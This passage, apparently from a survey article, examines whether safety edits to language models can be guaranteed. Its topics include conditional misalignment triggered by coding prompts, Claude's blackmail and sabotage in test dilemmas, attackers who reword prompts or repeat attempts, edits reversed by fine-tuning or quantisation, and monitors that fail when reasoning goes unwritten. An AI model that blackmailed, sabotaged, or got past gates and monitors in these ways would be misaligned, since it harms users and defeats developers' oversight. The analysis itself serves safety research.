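Ordinary tests can miss how far an edit's effects spread. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The models looked aligned on standard questions whatever the mixture. When the prompt began with a coding-related instruction, they gave misaligned answers, and they did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. The pattern held in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

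### Training that spreads too little

The opposite failure is a fix that works only on cases like the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in Claude, Anthropic's language model. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal through misbehaviour such as blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%.

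Training a model on cases like the test did not improve its results on separate audits of its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Three million tokens of a different dataset, in which the assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on the advice also did better on an audit.

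Some training fixes do work beyond the cases they were developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training fixes for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

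The same training can also have different results in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical alignment training to two models that had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave, and the models generalised to different values. Because the training examples alone don't determine the result, a guarantee about a disposition has to concern a particular edited model.

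### Attackers, long tasks and tools

A safety guarantee has to hold for the inputs an attacker would choose and for as many attempts as the attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In the experiments on memorised text, the results depended heavily on how the testers searched. When the model always chose its most likely next word, the new method left 14.5% of passages recoverable, and an older method called REVS left 12.6%. When the testers generated 21 outputs per passage in various ways and counted a passage as recoverable if any output succeeded, the new method did clearly better, with 24.5% against 32.0% for REVS. All these attempts used the passage's original opening as the prompt, so an attacker who also varied the prompt might recover more. The paper therefore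 claims only that the model recites less under the tested conditions, not that the information is gone.

Long tasks create a similar problem without an attacker. Limits on each step add up, as they do for a series of edits, so a proved limit of 0.1% per step allows up to a 20% chance of a harmful action over 200 steps. The proof would also have to cover the inputs the agent encounters during the task, including web pages, error messages and its own earlier mistakes.

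Giving a model tools can change its behaviour even when the request doesn't require them. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat. When they added tool descriptions to the training prompts, misbehaviour in the agent tests fell substantially, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. A guarantee that covers chat prompts should therefore not be assumed to cover the same requests with tools attached.

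### Later edits and other changes to the weights

Developers usually make more than one edit, and the damage may not grow steadily. After 50 edits against memorised text, with five neuron updates each, OLMo-7B's perplexity had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100 edits, it had risen by 53 on average over three orderings of the same edits, with a rise of 1.5 for one ordering and 108 for another. Extrapolating from the first 50 edits would have underestimated the average rise. A guarantee for a batch of edits therefore has to cover the whole batch, either in the order actually used or in every possible order.

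Later fine-tuning can undo an edit that was perfect when tested. Suppose a skill contributes a × b × s(x) to the output, where a and b are weights and s(x) is the skill's signal on input x. Setting both weights to zero removes the contribution on every input, and so does setting a to zero and leaving b at 1. Testing the outputs cannot distinguish the two edited models, but they can respond differently to further training because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Further training leaves both weights at zero in the first model, but it can move a away from zero in the second and bring the skill back.

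Uddin and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, which proves that black-box tests of a fixed model cannot rule out hidden behaviour that one harmless-looking update would reactivate. By contrast, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of benign fine-tuning, even on unrelated topics, can reverse emergent misalignment. In both cases, an update may change behaviour that was certified beforehand.

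Merging and quantisation change the weights without training. Averaging the weights of an edited model with those of the original halves the weight change, so a linear edit has half its effect at the edited layer. This improves locality but may restore the behaviour the edit removed. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. If 16 evenly spaced values cover the range from −0.08 to 0.08, they are about 0.011 apart. An edit that moves a weight by 0.001 then usually leaves the stored value the same, and about one time in eleven moves it by 0.011. The average change is about the same, but with a lot of added noise. A certificate for the full-precision model doesn't cover the quantised model unless the proof allows for rounding errors.

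Finally, an edit shouldn't weaken safeguards that already work. Uddin and colleagues cite evidence that steering a model in a random direction can break its safety training, and that removing refusals has side effects on other behaviour in very large models. Factual locality tests contain few prompts that a model should refuse, so the preserved set has to include them explicitly. It should also cover whatever monitors rely on. An edit that changes the model's written reasoning but not its answers could make a monitor that reads the reasoning ineffective.

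### What the available guarantees cover

The table compares six kinds of guarantee against these requirements: exact formulas for a linear layer, bounds on null-space edits, gates that are provably inactive when shut, proofs over a region of inputs, models built from separate records or modules, and statistical limits from random tests.

| Requirement | Linear layer | Null-space | Gated | Region proof | Modular design | Statistical |
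|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable definition | Vectors only | Vectors only | Says when the edit acts, not what is harmful | Yes, for simple rules | Says which record or module changes | Needs a judge |
| Removal and preservation | At one layer | At one layer | Preservation while shut | Both, in small networks | Exact for records, not for skills | Both, as rates |
| Attackers' inputs | Any key, at one layer | Sampled keys | Not if rewordings avoid the gate | Only inside the region | Only if nothing leaked elsewhere | No |
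| Long tasks and tools | No | No | While shut at every token | Very short sequences | While the changed part is unused | Only if the tests include them |
| Many edits | Exact sum | Bound loosens | False-alarm limits add up | New proof | Exact for separate records | New test |
| Later weight changes | Recalculate | Recalculate | Check again | New proof | Retraining may relearn the skill | New test |
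| Existing safeguards | At one layer | If their keys are in the sample | While shut | If a rule defines them | If they don't use the changed part | As a rate |

No column meets every requirement. Formulas for a single layer cover the widest range of inputs but provide the least information about behaviour. Region proofs establish behaviour, but only for simple rules in small networks.

### An example from chemistry

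Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving workable instructions for making nerve agents but keep answering questions about ordinary chemistry, including pesticides and the treatment of poisoning. The first difficulty is that it takes an expert to judge whether instructions are workable. A ban on naming certain chemicals would be easy to check, but it would block advice to doctors and miss instructions that use code names. An attacker could also ask for the steps one at a time, in separate conversations, so that each question looked like ordinary chemistry.

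A linear-layer formula would give the exact change the edit makes to the layer's output for any chemistry question, including ones nobody has asked. It would not prove that the later layers still give the right answer about pesticides, or that the dangerous instructions are gone.

For a null-space edit, the developer could collect keys from a large set of ordinary chemistry questions and limit the average change at those keys. Protecting these keys more fully may weaken the edit, because making a nerve agent draws on ordinary chemistry. If the hazardous prompts use the same directions as the protected ones, the projection removes most of the edit.

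A gate could switch on a refusal when it detects a hazardous request. Answers to other chemistry questions would provably stay the same as long as the gate stayed shut. But the weights would still contain the hazardous skill, and anyone who found a wording that the gate didn't detect could use it. Existing gates tend to miss rewordings, a fault that is tolerable when correcting facts but serious in a safety edit.

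A region proof could show that the edited model obeys a checkable rule for all small changes to the vectors that encode a listed request. As in the certified transformer, that region would probably contain no other sentence, so the proof would not cover any other request.

Modular design comes closer to removing knowledge from a model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) isolates dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, in modules that an operator can switch on or off. When a module is off, its weights cannot contribute to the answer to any prompt. The operator would still need separate evidence that the rest of the model hadn't learned the same material and couldn't work it out from ordinary chemistry. Switching the module off might also remove knowledge that a toxicologist needs.

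Testing on randomly drawn questions could bound how often an edit damages ordinary use. If an edit caused no harmful change on 3,000 random chemistry questions, the 3/N rule would put the rate of such changes on similar questions below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Three thousand failed attacks wouldn't justify a similar claim about whether the edit removed what it targeted, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

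### When a partial guarantee helps

One reply is that no single guarantee has to meet every requirement, because developers can combine it with tests and monitoring. This works well when the proof reduces the set of inputs that remain to be checked. Suppose the chemistry gate opens on 0.1% of ordinary traffic and logs each case. The other 99.9% need no test, provided the gate stays shut throughout. If 3,000 randomly chosen logged cases show no harmful change, the rate of harmful changes is below 0.1% among cases where the gate opens, and below one in a million across all traffic. Without the proof, developers would need three million tests with no harmful change to establish the same limit.

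A guarantee also helps when developers can see and reverse the remaining failures. A developer who finds that a gate blocks questions about antidotes can delete that gate and restore the old answers. If the change is spread across many weights, the developer may not be able to tell which edit caused the problem.

For removal, much depends on whether the other defences fail on the same inputs. If an edit misses 10% of hazardous requests and a monitor misses 10%, then 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but up to 10% could if the same unusual wordings defeat both. Monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may also become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring internal activations more urgent.

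A partial guarantee is of little use if it bounds a quantity with no known connection to the harm. For example, a bound on the change in one layer's output helps little if nobody can trace that change through the later layers. A partial guarantee can also be harmful if it leads developers to run fewer tests. If a single successful attack would be disastrous, a bound proved only for ordinary inputs, however tight, doesn't make up for the lack of a proof covering attacks.
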